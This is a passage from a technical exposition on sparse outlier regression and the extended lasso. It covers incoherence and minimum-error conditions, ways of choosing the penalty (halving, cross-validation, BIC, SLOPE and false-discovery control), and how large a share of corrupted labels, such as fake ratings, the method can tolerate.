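A single pair of points is enough to check the direction. With the clean point at 2, the corrupted point at 1, k = 1 and a large error, the corrupted point pulls with force 1 at distance 1, so the slope is 1/4 and the clean residual is 0.5. The method correctly flags the corrupted point. If the positions are swapped, the corrupted point pulls at distance 2 against a clean point at distance 1, which would give a slope of 2 and a clean residual of 2. This puts the clean point over the threshold, and the corrupted point's residual then settles at 0.5, so the method flags the clean point instead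 of the corrupted one.

The two labels in such a pair contradict each other, and the points can be distinguished only by their distance from the origin. Correcting the nearer point's label always takes a smaller change than correcting the farther point's label, so the method flags the nearer point regardless of which one is corrupted.

### Errors that cancel

The number α assumes that all the corrupted points push the line away from the same clean label. Often some of them will push the other way. Let s_i be 1 if the error at point i is positive and −1 if it is negative. When the method flags every corrupted point with the right sign, z_i equals s_i, and the shift at clean point j is k times

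Σ s_i x_j'(X_C'X_C)^(-1)x_i.

A weaker condition is then enough: this signed sum must be below 1 in absolute value at every clean point.

In the intercept model, the signed sum is the number of inflated labels minus the number of depressed ones, divided by n − t, so it can be much smaller than α. Suppose there are ten clean labels at 0, twenty false ones at 100 and twenty at −100. Four fifths of the labels are false and α is 4, but the signed sum is 0. The false labels' effects on the estimate cancel, so the estimate is exactly 0 and the method flags all forty false labels and no others. If all forty were at 100, the estimate would be 99.75 and the method would flag the ten clean labels instead.

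Zhao and Yu (2006) give an example for the ordinary lasso in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*. They generate 1,000 observations of three variables, the first two of which are independent and affect the response. The third doesn't affect it, but equals two thirds of the first plus two thirds of the second, plus independent noise. The analogue of α is 2/3 + 2/3 = 4/3. With true coefficients 2 and 3, the lasso selects the irrelevant variable first and never drops it. With coefficients −2 and 3, the two contributions cancel, and the lasso selects the right variables for a suitable λ. In sparse outlier regression, the two relevant variables correspond to corrupted observations and the irrelevant one to a clean observation.

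Relying on cancellation is risky when someone has chosen the errors. An adversary who knows the inputs can give every error the sign that pushes the line away from one clean label, so that the signed sum at that point equals the unsigned one. The theorem therefore uses α, which covers every combination of signs. Hired raters who all want to promote the same films don't need to plan this, since their errors will mostly have the same sign.

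The signed version is also limited because it assumes that every corrupted point pulls at full strength. A corrupted point whose error is too small to cross the threshold pulls less, so it may not cancel a larger error of the opposite sign.

### Can the lasso succeed without the condition?

If α is above 1, the theorem gives no guarantee, but the method doesn't necessarily fail. Research on the lasso has largely settled this question for signed recovery.

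When there is no noise, *Sharp thresholds for high-dimensional and noisy recovery of sparsity* (Wainwright, 2006) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for the lasso to have a solution with the correct signs. For sparse outlier regression, these conditions require the signed sum to be at most 1 in absolute value at every clean point, and every true error to be large enough that the bias in its estimate doesn't cancel or reverse it. So if the signed sum exceeds 1 in absolute value at any clean point, no choice of λ gives signed recovery.

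Zhao and Yu prove that the signed condition is almost necessary and sufficient when the data are noisy. They call it the irrepresentable condition because it limits how well the relevant variables can represent an irrelevant one. The probability that the lasso selects the right variables with the right signs tends to 1 as the sample grows if every signed sum stays below 1 by a fixed margin. It does not tend to 1 if signed sums of 1 or more keep occurring, even if we choose λ after seeing the data.

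However, they prove necessity only for a fixed number of variables, and say that they found it difficult to extend the proof to a growing number. The proof therefore doesn't cover sparse outlier regression, where the variables are the observations and each new rating adds one.

Wainwright closes this gap with an argument that works for any fixed design and any sample size, and it carries over to sparse outlier regression. Suppose the signed sum at clean point j is 1.2 and the method has achieved signed recovery. Every corrupted point then pulls with force k in the direction of its error, so the residual at point j is e_j − 1.2k. This is within the threshold only if e_j is positive. If the noise is symmetric around zero, that happens at most half the time, so the probability of signed recovery is at most one half, whatever λ is. Choosing the threshold after seeing the data doesn't help, because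 the sign of e_j doesn't depend on k.

The true success rate is often much lower than the upper bound of one half. Zhao and Yu generated 100 random designs with 100 observations and 32 variables, five of them relevant, and simulated each 1,000 times. They counted a run as a success if any λ gave the right variables with the right signs. Almost every run succeeded in designs whose largest signed sum was below about 0.8, and hardly any did when it was above about 1.3. The success rate changed most steeply around 1. So the condition is a good guide at ordinary sample sizes as well as in the limit.

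In that experiment, 67 of the 100 designs violated the condition. In another, with 32 variables, a quarter of them relevant, only 22% of random correlation matrices satisfied it. Those figures are too pessimistic for sparse outlier regression, where the design matrix is I − H. If there are many more observations than features and no input is extreme, the entries of H are small, so the columns of I − H are nearly orthogonal. The number of corrupted points this allows has to be calculated separately.

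Subset recovery does not require α < 1, because a large enough threshold flags nothing and so never flags a clean point. In the ten-point example with a = 12 and an error of 24, the method flags the ten clean points when the threshold k is below 1.87 and no points when k is above 1.87. It does not flag the corrupted point at any threshold. With an error of 2,400, the safe threshold rises to 187. When α is below 1, a safe threshold depends only on α and the noise, however large the errors are, so the company can use a threshold low enough to flag some corrupted points.

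The condition comes from the l1 penalty. Zhao and Yu attribute the lasso's failures to its shrinkage of large coefficients, which lets irrelevant variables enter the model to compensate. In sparse outlier regression, the same shrinkage means that flagged points still exert a limited pull on the fit. Some non-convex penalties remove that pull because they stop growing once an error is large. Loh and Wainwright (2014) prove in *Support recovery without incoherence* that such penalties can recover the right set without any incoherence condition if the coefficients are sufficiently large.

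## How large must an error be to be found, and how is the penalty chosen?

The conditions in the last section keep clean points off the list, but they don't guarantee that every corrupted point gets onto it. In the ten-point example with a = 5 and k = 1, α is 0.5 and the method never flags a clean label. Whether it flags the wrong one depends on the size of the error:

| Error | Slope | Corrupted residual | Flagged |
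|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.86 | none |
| 3.5 | 0.50 | 1.00 | none |
| 4 | 0.50 | 1.50 | the corrupted point |
| 24 | 0.50 | 21.50 | the corrupted point |

An error of 3 tilts the fitted line enough to keep its own residual below the threshold, so the list stays empty, which is subset recovery without exact recovery. The method detects only errors above 3.5, which is also the amount by which it underestimated the error of 24. An error must be larger than this bias because shrinkage otherwise reduces its estimate to zero.

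### The minimum-error condition

Zhang and colleagues prove the general version (Theorem 3 in the preprint). Suppose that the conditions for subset recovery hold and that every error is larger in size than a floor G. Then the flagged set equals T. The floor is

G = max |u_i| + k · max Σ_l |(P_TT^(-1))_il|,

where u = P_TT^(-1)(Pε)_T, the maxima run over the corrupted points i, and the sum runs over the corrupted points l.

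The proof takes two lines. The first equation for the minimum in the last section gives

γ̂_T − γ_T = u − k P_TT^(-1) z_T,

and the entries of z_T lie between −1 and 1, so no estimated error is off by more than G. If the true error is larger than G, its estimate can't be zero and can't have the wrong sign. The theorem therefore gives signed recovery as well. The argument also works point by point: if three of five errors exceed G, the method flags at least those three.

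The noise term u looks opaque, but the formula for P_TT^(-1) from the last section simplifies it to

u_i = ε_i − x_i'(β̂_C − β).

This is the corrupted point's own noise minus the error, at that position, of the line fitted to the clean points. This uncertainty in estimating γ_i would remain even if T were known, and no choice of penalty reduces it.

The shrinkage term is k times the largest row sum of P_TT^(-1). For point i the row sum is

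1 + x_i'(X_C'X_C)^(-1)x_i + Σ |x_i'(X_C'X_C)^(-1)x_l|,

where the last sum runs over the other corrupted points l. The 1 comes from soft-thresholding. The next term is the point's own tilting of the line, and the sum is the most that the other corrupted points can add to the tilt. In the ten-point example with a = 5, this gives 1 + 25/10 = 3.5.

With a single corrupted point, the shrinkage term equals k/(1 − h_i). Company A can compute this for every rating to see how large an error there would have to be to be found, if all the other labels were correct and there were no noise. A point with leverage 0.9 needs an error ten times the threshold.

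With several corrupted points, the floor is for the worst case, in which they all pull the estimate in the same direction. In the intercept model with k = 1, ten clean labels at 0, three false labels at 100 and one false label that is too low, the floor is 1.4. But the three high labels push the estimate up, away from the low one, so the method flags the low label once its error exceeds 0.8, which is less than the threshold k.

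### A window for the penalty

As the last section required, the penalty k must be at least 2e_max/(1 − α) so that noise doesn't push clean points over the threshold. Under the minimum-error condition, k can be at most the smallest error minus the noise term, all divided by the largest row sum.

In the ten-point example with a = 5, suppose that e_max is 0.2 and the noise term is also 0.2. The lower limit is 0.8. If the error is 10, the upper limit is 9.8/3.5 = 2.8, and every threshold in between gives exact recovery. If the error is 3, the upper limit is 0.8 as well, and the window closes. (The theorem is somewhat cautious here. Its factor of 2 leaves a margin that the method doesn't need, and in this example any k above 0.4 already protects the clean points.)

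Higher leverage raises the lower limit on the threshold and reduces the upper limit. If we move the corrupted point out to a = 9 and keep the noise the same, the lower limit rises to 4 and the row sum to 9.1. The theorem then guarantees that some threshold works only if the error exceeds 36.6.

When α is above 1, there may be no window of suitable λ. She and Owen plot the l1 solution for every relevant λ on a well-known artificial data set of 75 observations, in which the first ten are outliers and the next four are clean points with high leverage. The method flags the four clean points at every λ and tends to miss the ten outliers, so better tuning can't fix the problem.

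### The floor in numbers

To see what the condition means in units of noise, take the orthogonal design from the last section, in which each corrupted point shares its direction with one clean point. Let there be 1,000 points, 50 of them corrupted, and let each corrupted point lie half as far from the origin as its clean partner, so that α is 0.5. The noise has standard deviation σ. Leaving out the constants that set the probability of success, the bound of Zhang and colleagues comes to this:

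| Part of the floor | Formula | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Noise term | √(2 log t) × √1.25 | 3.1σ |
| Threshold k | 2/(1 − α) × √(2 log 2(n − t)) | 15.5σ |
| Shrinkage term | 1.25 × k | 19.4σ |
| Floor | noise term + shrinkage term | 22.6σ |

(The paper prints the threshold with √(log 2(n − t)). The tail bound in its proof gives √(2 log 2(n − t)), which the table uses. The printed version would put the floor at 16.9σ.)

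Errors above 22.6σ are sufficient but far from necessary for exact recovery in this design. The design has exactly as many clean points as features, so least squares fits the clean labels perfectly and e_max is zero. A tiny threshold would then flag the nearer point in each of the 50 pairs and nothing else, which is correct only because all 50 of those points are corrupted.

A more typical design has many more points than features. Suppose there are only 50 directions, each with 19 clean points and one corrupted point, all at the same distance from the origin. Then α is 1/19, and the same calculation gives a floor of 11.5σ, or 7.2σ without the spare factor of 2 in the threshold.

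The second figure is close to the best that any method could do. Butucea, Ndaoud and colleagues (2015), in *Variable selection with Hamming loss*, study a simpler problem in which every observation is just an error term plus Gaussian noise, as if we already knew β. They prove that exact recovery becomes possible, as the sample grows, once the errors reach

σ(√(2 log(n − t)) + √(2 log t)),

and that it is impossible below that level. (They assume that t grows without limit but stays below half of n.) With 950 clean and 50 corrupted points, the sum is 3.7σ + 2.8σ = 6.5σ.

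The largest of 950 noise terms is about 3.7σ, so the threshold must be at least that high. A corrupted point's own noise can cancel part of its error, by about 2.8σ in the worst case among 50 such points. The errors must therefore exceed the threshold by that much, which puts them at about 6.5σ. The result holds in the limit of many points. With 1,000 points, errors of exactly 6.5σ and a threshold of 3.7σ, the chance of identifying all the corrupted points and no others is about 72%.

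With a million points and the same corrupted share, the ideal floor is 9.9σ.

For random inputs, the explicit bound in Zhang and colleagues' appendix is much worse, of order σ√(t log n). The extra √t comes from crudely bounding the row sums of P_TT^(-1) through its eigenvalues. With 1,000 standard Gaussian points, 15 features and 50 corrupted labels, the row sums are typically about 1.2, but the bound on them is about 8. The general formula for G avoids the extra √t.

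### Halving the penalty until the residuals look clean

An analyst can't compute the window because both ends depend on T and the noise, but knowing σ alone would help a good deal. Butucea and colleagues show that in their simpler problem, the threshold σ√(2 log n) achieves exact recovery whenever the errors are above the ideal floor, without knowing t or the size of the errors. For regression, She and Owen derive a similar threshold, adjusted for leverage, but prefer not to use it because σ is hard to estimate when there are many outliers.

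Zhang and colleagues propose an algorithm that doesn't need σ:

1. Start with λ so large that k is twice the largest least squares residual. At this level the method flags nothing.
2. Run sparse outlier regression and set the flagged points aside.
3. Fit ordinary least squares to the remaining l points. Estimate the noise level by σ̂, the median absolute residual multiplied by l/(l − p).
4. Stop if no remaining residual exceeds (2.5/c̄) √(log 2n) σ̂ in size. Otherwise halve λ and return to step 2.

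The constant c̄ is the analyst's only input. It must be small enough that the corrupted share plus the probability that a noise term is smaller than c̄σ is below one half. Then more than half of the residuals should be larger than about c̄σ, so σ̂/c̄ is at least about σ, and the cutoff in step 4 is above the largest noise term. For Gaussian noise, c̄ = 0.2 allows up to about a third of the labels to be corrupted.

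While any corrupted point remains unflagged, the largest residual among the unflagged points is roughly the size of an error minus some noise. Once all the corrupted points are flagged, the largest remaining residual is only noise. The algorithm's stopping threshold should lie between these two levels.

Halving λ works if every value between some λ* and 2λ* gives exact recovery, because a sequence that starts above λ* and halves each time must include a value in that interval. Even if the starting value is a thousand times too high, the search needs at most ten fits.

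Theorem 7 in the preprint states that the algorithm recovers T exactly with high probability. The price is a longer list of conditions:

- The errors must exceed the floor computed at 2λ* instead of λ*, and also a bound that comes from the stopping rule. No choice of c̄ brings that bound below 7.5σ√(log 2n), which is 21σ for 1,000 points.
- The number of observations must be at least of order p². The exact requirement is much more severe. With 15 features, Gaussian noise and very few corrupted points, it comes to about ten million observations if we set the theorem's unspecified constant to 1.
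- The largest error must stay below a cap of order σ√(log n) n^(1/2+c)/t, for some c between 0 and 1/2.
- The inputs must be spread evenly enough that no point has unusual leverage.

The cap is strange for a method whose appeal is that huge errors do no more harm than large ones. It is there because step 3 uses ordinary least squares, so a huge error that the method hasn't flagged yet distorts the residuals of all the other points. The cap also limits the number of corrupted points, because it has to lie above the floor. Together with the requirement on n, this restricts the theorem to cases where the share of corrupted points shrinks towards zero as the data set grows.

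The condition on leverage also matters in practice. In the ten-point example with a = 5 and an error of 24, every threshold below 6.86 gives exact recovery. But the algorithm stops immediately and returns an empty list, because the corrupted residual starts at only twice the median residual, far below the cutoff. The same happens for an error of any size, because without noise all the residuals grow in proportion to the error.

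Zhang and colleagues' simulations are more encouraging than the theorem. They used 15 Gaussian features, between 1,000 and 30,000 observations, and corruption rates from 5% to 40%, with 20 runs for each combination. The algorithm recovered T exactly in all 20 runs over a large part of this range. It did better with more data and less corruption.

However, the simulated errors were very large. With 2,000 observations, they could range from 29σ to 129σ. The cutoff in step 4, with the value c̄ = 0.2 used throughout, is about 24σ for that sample size. So the experiments hardly tested errors that the stopping rule might miss, and errors between the ideal floor and 24σ are the ones an analyst might hope to find.

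### Why cross-validation picks too small a penalty

Cross-validation is the usual way to choose a lasso penalty. It fits the model on part of the data for each candidate λ, predicts the labels of the rest, and keeps the λ that predicts best. Zhang and colleagues compared this with the halving algorithm on 2,000 observations, using four fifths for fitting and the rest for testing. Cross-validation estimated β fairly accurately but failed completely at subset recovery, because it tended to choose very small values of λ and so flagged clean points.

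The held-out labels can also be wrong. She and Owen point out that a large prediction error may therefore mean that the estimate of β is poor, or only that the label is wrong. To address this in their own robust regression method, Centofanti and colleagues give suspicious held-out entries less weight when they average the squared prediction errors.

But clean test data wouldn't be enough, because cross-validation is used to select the threshold that predicts best, and that threshold is usually too low for identifying T. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison with verified test labels, the results were similar.

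The ten-point example shows why. With a = 5, the true slope is 0 and the fitted slope is k/2, since the flagged point still pulls with force k, so a lower threshold always gives better predictions. Lowering the threshold does no harm without noise, but with noisy labels a low threshold flags many clean points. This barely hurts the predictions, because a flagged point stays in the regression with a capped pull. The common choice in Huber regression is k = 1.345σ, which loses only about 5% efficiency when the noise is Gaussian and no label is wrong. It would flag about 18% of the clean points, or 170 out of 950.

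For the same reason, better estimates of the prediction error don't solve the problem. *Error estimation and adaptive tuning for unregularized robust M-estimator* (2023) gives a consistent estimate of the out-of-sample error of Huber regression and related methods, and chooses the threshold that minimises it. In the limit, this threshold predicts as well as the best one in the range searched. That is useful for estimating β, but minimising prediction error is still the wrong target for a company that wants to identify the corrupted points.

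Sasai and Fujisawa (2025), in *An Easily Tunable Approach to Robust and Sparse High-Dimensional Linear Regression*, handle the unknown noise level more directly. They start from a deliberately high guess, then alternate between estimating β with Huber's loss, using the current noise estimate, and re-estimating the noise level from the residuals. Each new noise estimate is the median of several group averages, which a few huge residuals can't distort much. An adversary may choose the positions and sizes of the errors, and the analyst doesn't need to know how many there are.

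The method's guarantees bound the errors in the coefficients and the intercept, but they don't cover which observations are corrupted. The method therefore makes robust regression easier to tune but doesn't solve the identification problem. An analyst could try using its noise estimate in a threshold such as σ√(2 log n), but that would need a separate proof.

### Charging a price for each flag

She and Owen choose the penalty with a version of the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which adds a charge for every parameter to a measure of how badly the model fits. They can't apply it to the original data for the reason given above. Instead they apply it to the reduced problem in γ alone, which amounts to m = n − p observations. There the errors are the coefficients to estimate, so none of the transformed observations is an outlier. If the method flags q points, the criterion is

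m log(RSS/m) + (q + 1)(log m + 1),

where RSS is the remaining sum of squared residuals. The standard BIC charges log m per parameter. She and Owen added 1 because it worked better in their simulations.

The criterion can dip at the ends of the range of λ, so they consider only solutions that flag at most half of the points, smooth the curve, and choose the local minimum with the widest valley around it, which may not be the overall minimum.

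When few points are corrupted, flagging a point with residual r lowers the criterion's first term by about r²/σ² and raises the rest by log m + 1. Flagging therefore lowers the criterion if |r| is larger than σ√(log m + 1), which is 2.8σ with 1,000 observations and 15 features. Exact recovery needs a threshold of about 3.7σ. At 2.8σ, the criterion should wrongly flag about 0.5% of the clean points, not far from the 0.7% in She and Owen's simulations with ten outliers, which used hard thresholding.

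The BIC threshold grows like √(log n) and the largest noise term like √(2 log n), so the gap between them widens with more data. Among a million clean points, BIC would flag about 120 by chance.

BIC is still a reasonable way to choose the penalty. She and Owen's outliers had errors of 5σ, but with ten outliers among 1,000 points, even someone who knew β would need errors of at least 5.9σ to find the exact set reliably. With 200 outliers, their method missed fewer than one per run on average and flagged about 17 of the 800 clean points. For errors of that size, an analyst has to accept some mistakes and can only choose between missing more outliers and flagging more clean points. BIC remains popular for choosing the penalty. *Outlier detection in state-space models using mean-shift penalisation* tries thresholds from 2 up to the largest standardised residual and keeps the fit with the lowest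 BIC.

### Controlling the share of false flags

An analyst who doesn't need a perfect list can instead limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of clean points among the flagged ones. If A finds all 50 false ratings and tolerates a rate of 5%, it will wrongly accuse two or three customers on average.

This makes smaller errors detectable. Butucea and colleagues also work out when the number of mistakes, counting both kinds, becomes negligible compared with t. To leading order, the errors then need to exceed only σ√(2 log((n − t)/t)), which is 2.4σ in the running example, compared with 6.5σ for exactness. (In a sample of 1,000 this is too optimistic. At exactly 2.4σ, their rule would still miss about half of the corrupted points.)

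Virouleau, Guilloux and colleagues (2017), in *High-Dimensional Robust Regression and Outliers Detection with SLOPE*, build such a limit into the mean-shift model. SLOPE is a relative of the lasso that sorts the estimated errors by size and penalises the largest most heavily. The weight for the i-th largest is

σΦ^(-1)(1 − iq/(2n)),

where q is the target rate and Φ^(-1) is the inverse of the Gaussian distribution function. With 1,000 points and q = 5%, the weights fall from 4.1σ for the largest error to 3.0σ for the fiftieth. The first flag thus needs strong evidence. Later ones need less, because one more false flag changes the share less when the list is already long.

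They prove that, as the sample grows, the share of outliers the method finds tends to 1, while the false discovery rate ends up at or below q. This guarantee requires errors larger than 2(1 + ρ)σ√(log n), where ρ is at least 10.8. For 1,000 points, this threshold is at least 62σ, nearly three times the 22.6σ in the orthogonal example. The theorem also excludes extreme inputs, requires the number of outliers to grow, and assumes that σ is known.

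In the simulations, SLOPE detected much smaller errors. Virouleau and colleagues generated 5,000 observations with 20 features, corrupted between 1% and 50% of the labels, and made the errors either 4.1σ or 20.6σ. They estimated σ from the residuals of a Huber regression. SLOPE was the only method that kept the false discovery rate at its 5% target, and for the small errors it found over 30% more of the outliers than earlier methods.

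Part of that advantage comes from how the competing methods were tuned. The extended lasso used a fixed penalty of 2σ√(log n), which is 5.8σ here. Even with β known, a threshold that high would catch only about 4% of errors of size 4.1σ. The researchers ran She and Owen's method with soft thresholding, although She and Owen recommend hard thresholding. The researchers also included a lasso tuned by cross-validation, which they expected to fail, and its results were very unstable.

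A small real example shows what the different goals mean in practice. Virouleau and colleagues took the driving distance and accuracy of 197 male professional golfers and added eight women as known outliers. SLOPE flagged all eight women and two of the men. She and Owen's method, tuned by BIC, flagged no men but missed some of the women. The extended lasso flagged one woman and nobody else. Only SLOPE found everyone, though two of its ten flags were men, which is well above 5%. (The target applies to the average over many data sets, and the researchers argue that the two men look unusual as well.)

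An analyst can also control false flags without changing the penalty. RANSAC fits the model to many small random subsets of the data and keeps the fit that is close to the most points. *Controllable RANSAC-based Anomaly Detection via Hypothesis Testing* (2024) computes a p-value for each point that RANSAC flags, accounting for the fact that the same data determined which points to test. Dropping the flags with large p-values then keeps the false positive rate at a chosen level, such as 5%. This level limits the chance of flagging each clean point, not the share of flags that are false, so the list for a large data set could still contain many clean points.

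*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes a test that requires a set of clean observations but not a linear model. The test ranks each doubtful point against the clean ones by how unusual it is, turns the rank into a p-value, and applies a standard procedure for controlling the false discovery rate. The clean observations must come from the same distribution as the uncorrupted points under test.

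The test needs a fair number of clean observations, because with N of them the smallest possible p-value is 1/(N + 1). Suppose A wants to find 50 false ratings among 1,000 at a false discovery rate of 5%. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure flags 50 ratings only if all their p-values are at most 0.0025, so A would need at least 399 verified ratings. With only 100, A couldn't flag any ratings unless at least 199 looked stranger than all the verified ones.

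## What share of corrupted points can be tolerated?

Two results on this question seem to conflict. Zhang and colleagues' result requires an upper limit on the corrupted share, even for random, well-behaved inputs. Nguyen and Tran prove that the extended lasso finds every error and its sign "even when the fraction of corruption is arbitrarily close to one".

Both results hold, because they make different assumptions about the errors. Zhang and colleagues' limit covers every combination of error signs, including the worst one. Nguyen and Tran assume the errors are unrelated to the inputs, so the corrupted points' effects on the fitted line largely cancel.

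### When the errors can have any signs

Suppose all the inputs are standard Gaussian, with p features and many more observations than features. Then X_C'X_C is close to n − t times the identity matrix, and the incoherence number becomes

α ≈ the largest, over clean points j, of Σ |x_j'x_i| / (n − t).

A typical clean point has length √p. Its product with a random corrupted point is then roughly Gaussian with standard deviation √p, and the average size of such a product is √(2p/π). Adding up t of them gives

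α ≈ t√(2p/π) / (n − t).

This is below 1 when the corrupted share is below 1/(1 + √(2p/π)), which is about 38% for 4 features, 24% for 15 and 12% for 90. For large p, the tolerable share falls roughly in proportion to 1/√p. Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't raise the tolerable share, because t and n − t grow together.

This rough estimate is optimistic because it uses the length of a typical point, while the condition has to hold at every clean point. The longest clean point is the easiest to push over the threshold. Among 1,500 Gaussian points with 15 features, its length is about 6.2, compared with 3.9 for a typical point. Using 6.2 instead lowers the limit from 24% to 17%.

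Zhang and colleagues measured α on four data sets. One was synthetic, with 15 standard Gaussian features. The other three came from a public repository: Combined Cycle Power Plant (4 features), a set of temperature forecasts (21) and YearPredictionMSD (90), which relates audio features of songs to their release year. They drew random samples from each real data set and standardised the features. They used sample sizes of 5, 20 and 100 times the number of features, varied the corrupted share, and averaged 20 trials per setting. The noise had standard deviation 0.1, and the errors had random signs and sizes of at least 10σ√(log 2n).

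They report where α approaches 1 for three of the four data sets. The fourth column below repeats the estimate for the longest clean point, with 100 observations per feature.

| Data set | Features | Limit, typical clean point | Limit, longest clean point | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined Cycle Power Plant | 4 | 38% | 24% | 20–25% |
| Synthetic | 15 | 24% | 17% | about 15% |
| YearPredictionMSD | 90 | 12% | 9% | about 5% |

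The corrected estimate works well for the first two data sets but is too high for the songs. A few unusual songs could explain the gap. If the longest clean point were two and a half times the typical length, instead of the 1.3 times expected for Gaussian inputs, the limit would be 5%. Correlated features can't explain the gap, since α stays the same under any invertible linear change of features.

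In the same experiment, subset and exact recovery became more frequent with more data and fewer corrupted points. (The paper prints the penalty as 2√(log 2(n − t))/n, without the factor σ that its theory includes. Taken literally, with 1,500 synthetic observations this would put more than a quarter of the errors below the flagging threshold, and exact recovery would almost never happen. The factor is probably missing only from the text.)

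### What an adversary can do with this

An adversary who knows the inputs can reach the worst case by choosing only the signs of the errors, so that they all shift the fit the same way at one clean point with a long input vector. An adversary who can also choose which labels to corrupt will pick the points whose input vectors align best with that one, in either direction. Errors at these points shift the fit more along that vector, and corrupting them leaves fewer clean points to constrain it there. For 1,500 points and 15 features, the same kind of estimate then puts the limit at about 5% instead of 17%.

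Zhang and colleagues prove a formal version for sub-Gaussian inputs, whose tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's (Proposition 20 in the preprint). Write B for the largest singular value of X_T, which measures how far the corrupted inputs stretch in any one direction. Leaving out constants that depend on the distribution of the inputs, subset recovery holds with high probability if n − t is at least of order p and

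n − t > √t · B · (√p + log n + √(p log n)),

with the penalty set high enough for the noise. If the corrupted points are a random sample, B is about √t when t is large compared with p. The right-hand side is then proportional to t, so the condition puts an upper limit on t/(n − t), as in the estimate.

The logarithmic terms make this limit stricter than necessary. They come from bounding the length of the longest clean point, where the proof replaces √(p + Δ) with √p + Δ, although √p + √Δ would suffice. With 1,500 points and 15 features, the bracket is 21.7, three and a half times the longest clean point's actual length of 6.2.

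The corrupted inputs enter the condition only through t and B, so the proposition covers an adversary who submits new points and chooses their inputs. Making those inputs ten times as long multiplies B by ten, and the guarantee then allows only about a tenth as many corrupted points. The proposition doesn't cover an adversary who looks through an existing data set and picks which labels to change, because the remaining clean points are then no longer a random sample.

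For exact recovery, Proposition 21 adds a minimum size for the errors. Apart from the constants that set the probability of success, it is

(2σ/b) · (√(log t) + √t · √(log 2(n − t)) / (1 − α)),

where b is the smallest eigenvalue of P_TT. With a fixed corrupted share, this floor grows at least as fast as √n, but only because of the loose factor √t mentioned in the last section. For Gaussian inputs, the row sums that it replaces stay below about 2 whenever α is below 1, so the floor has to rise only like √(log n).

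### When the errors ignore the inputs

Now suppose that someone fixes the positions and signs of the errors before the inputs are drawn. The quantity that matters is then the signed sum from the section on false flags,

Σ s_i x_j'x_i / (n − t),

where s_i is the sign of error i. Its terms are positive or negative at random, so they mostly cancel. The sum of t of them is typically of order √t instead of t, and its standard deviation at a typical clean point is √(tp)/(n − t).

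The largest of n such sums is about √(2 log n) times the standard deviation. Writing η for the corrupted share t/n, all of them are below 1 if

n > 2pη log n / (1 − η)².

More data now helps, because the corrupted points' combined pull grows like √n and the resistance of the clean points grows like n. For 15 features, the estimate gives these sample sizes:

| Corrupted share | α at a typical clean point | Observations needed | Clean points among them |
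|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.1 | 350 | 175 |
| 90% | 28 | 27,600 | 2,760 |
| 99% | 306 | 4.6 million | 46,000 |

At a 99% share, α exceeds its limit three-hundredfold, yet with enough data the clean residuals still stay below the threshold. (These figures leave no margin for noise, so a real data set would need more.)

The same calculation shows why simulations with random signs can succeed at corruption shares that the incoherence condition rules out. With 2,000 observations, 15 features and 40% of the labels corrupted, α is about 2 at a typical clean point, but the largest signed sum is about 0.34.

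The errors don't have to be half positive and half negative. Even if every error is positive, x_j'x_i is as likely to be negative as positive, because the inputs are symmetric around zero. *Consistent Estimation for PCA and Sparse Regression with Oblivious Outliers* (2021) also uses this symmetry. Multiplying an observation's label and inputs by −1 reverses the sign of its error but leaves β unchanged and the inputs Gaussian, so flipping observations at random makes any fixed set of errors symmetric.

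This argument fails if the model has an intercept. The intercept's input is 1 for every observation, so flipping would change it, and errors of the same sign all push the intercept in the same direction. If every false rating is too high, the intercept adds t/(n − t) to the signed sum at each clean point, and the limit is again one half, however much data there is. Nguyen and Tran's theorem avoids this by assuming that every input has mean zero, which rules out a column of ones.

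### The theorem and its price

Nguyen and Tran allow more features than observations, as long as only a few of them affect the label. Call the number of these active features d. (They call it k, which here denotes the flagging threshold.) Because the extended lasso penalises β as well, it can drop the other p − d features, and d takes the place of p in the estimate. The sample size should then exceed a multiple of

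dη log n / (1 − η)².

For independent standard Gaussian inputs, their Theorem 2 requires a multiple of

d log(p − d) · η log n / (1 − η)²,

together with a smaller requirement of order d log(p − d)/(1 − η). With high probability, the extended lasso then has a unique solution, which gets the sign of every coefficient and every error right, including the zeros. The theorem sets the flagging threshold at 4σ√(log n), or 10.5σ for 1,000 observations. The active coefficients and the errors must also exceed minimum sizes. For the errors, this floor is a multiple of σ√(log n) plus a term that vanishes as n grows with the share fixed.

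The factor log(p − d) comes from the penalty on β, which has to be strong enough to exclude all p − d irrelevant features. But the penalty also shrinks the active coefficients, which shifts the fit at every clean point. The same factor appears in the ordinary lasso, which needs about d log(p − d) observations when there are no gross errors.

Corruption adds a factor of log n to the number of observations needed to recover the signs exactly, because every clean point must stay below the threshold. Estimation doesn't require this. Nguyen and Tran show that order d log p observations are enough to estimate the coefficients and errors with a small total error when a small constant share of the labels is corrupted. They need log n times as many to recover the signs exactly, but the extra factor disappears if the corrupted share is at most about 1/log n.

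"Arbitrarily close to one" means the theorem holds for any fixed share of corrupted points below one, given enough data. The amount of data needed rises steeply with that share, since going from 50% to 99% corrupted multiplies η/(1 − η)² by almost 5,000.

Their Theorem 3 shows that the extended lasso can't do much better. If the sample size is below a smaller multiple of the same expression, with log n replaced by the logarithm of the number of clean points, then with probability tending to one no solution has the correct signs. The theorem covers only the extended lasso, so another method might need less data.

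The two theorems give the same scaling for the sample size but different constants. With the penalties from Theorem 2, the constant in the main requirement is at least 192 for success and about 1/27 for failure. For 128 features, 13 of them active, and half the labels corrupted, the success theorem requires about 300,000 observations. The failure theorem, if it applied at this size, would rule out only samples below about 90.

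Nguyen and Tran's simulations help fill this gap. They corrupted half of the observations at random positions, with p equal to 128, 256 or 512 and noise of standard deviation 0.1. The number of active features, d, was 0.1p, 0.5p^0.75 or 0.2p/log(0.2p), and each point on their curves averages 100 trials. A trial counted as a success only if the signs of all the coefficients and errors were right. In every setting, the success rate began to fall sharply once n/log n dropped to about 2d log(p − d). For 128 features and 13 active ones, that is about 830 observations, far fewer than the 300,000 in the theorem.

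Nguyen and Tran describe the simulated errors as Gaussian, but a Gaussian distribution produces some values close to zero. Even after their model multiplies the errors by √n, about six of the 415 would fall below the flagging threshold if they were standard Gaussian, and almost every trial would fail. The simulated errors were presumably much larger or bounded away from zero. The results therefore support the predicted sample size but provide little evidence about small errors.

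### Accidents and attacks

Nguyen and Tran's assumption suits typing mistakes and random sensor failures, which usually have nothing to do with the inputs. Their proof uses the assumption twice. The signs must be independent of the corrupted inputs so that the pulls add up to order √t, and the combined pull must be independent of the clean inputs so that it doesn't single out any clean point.

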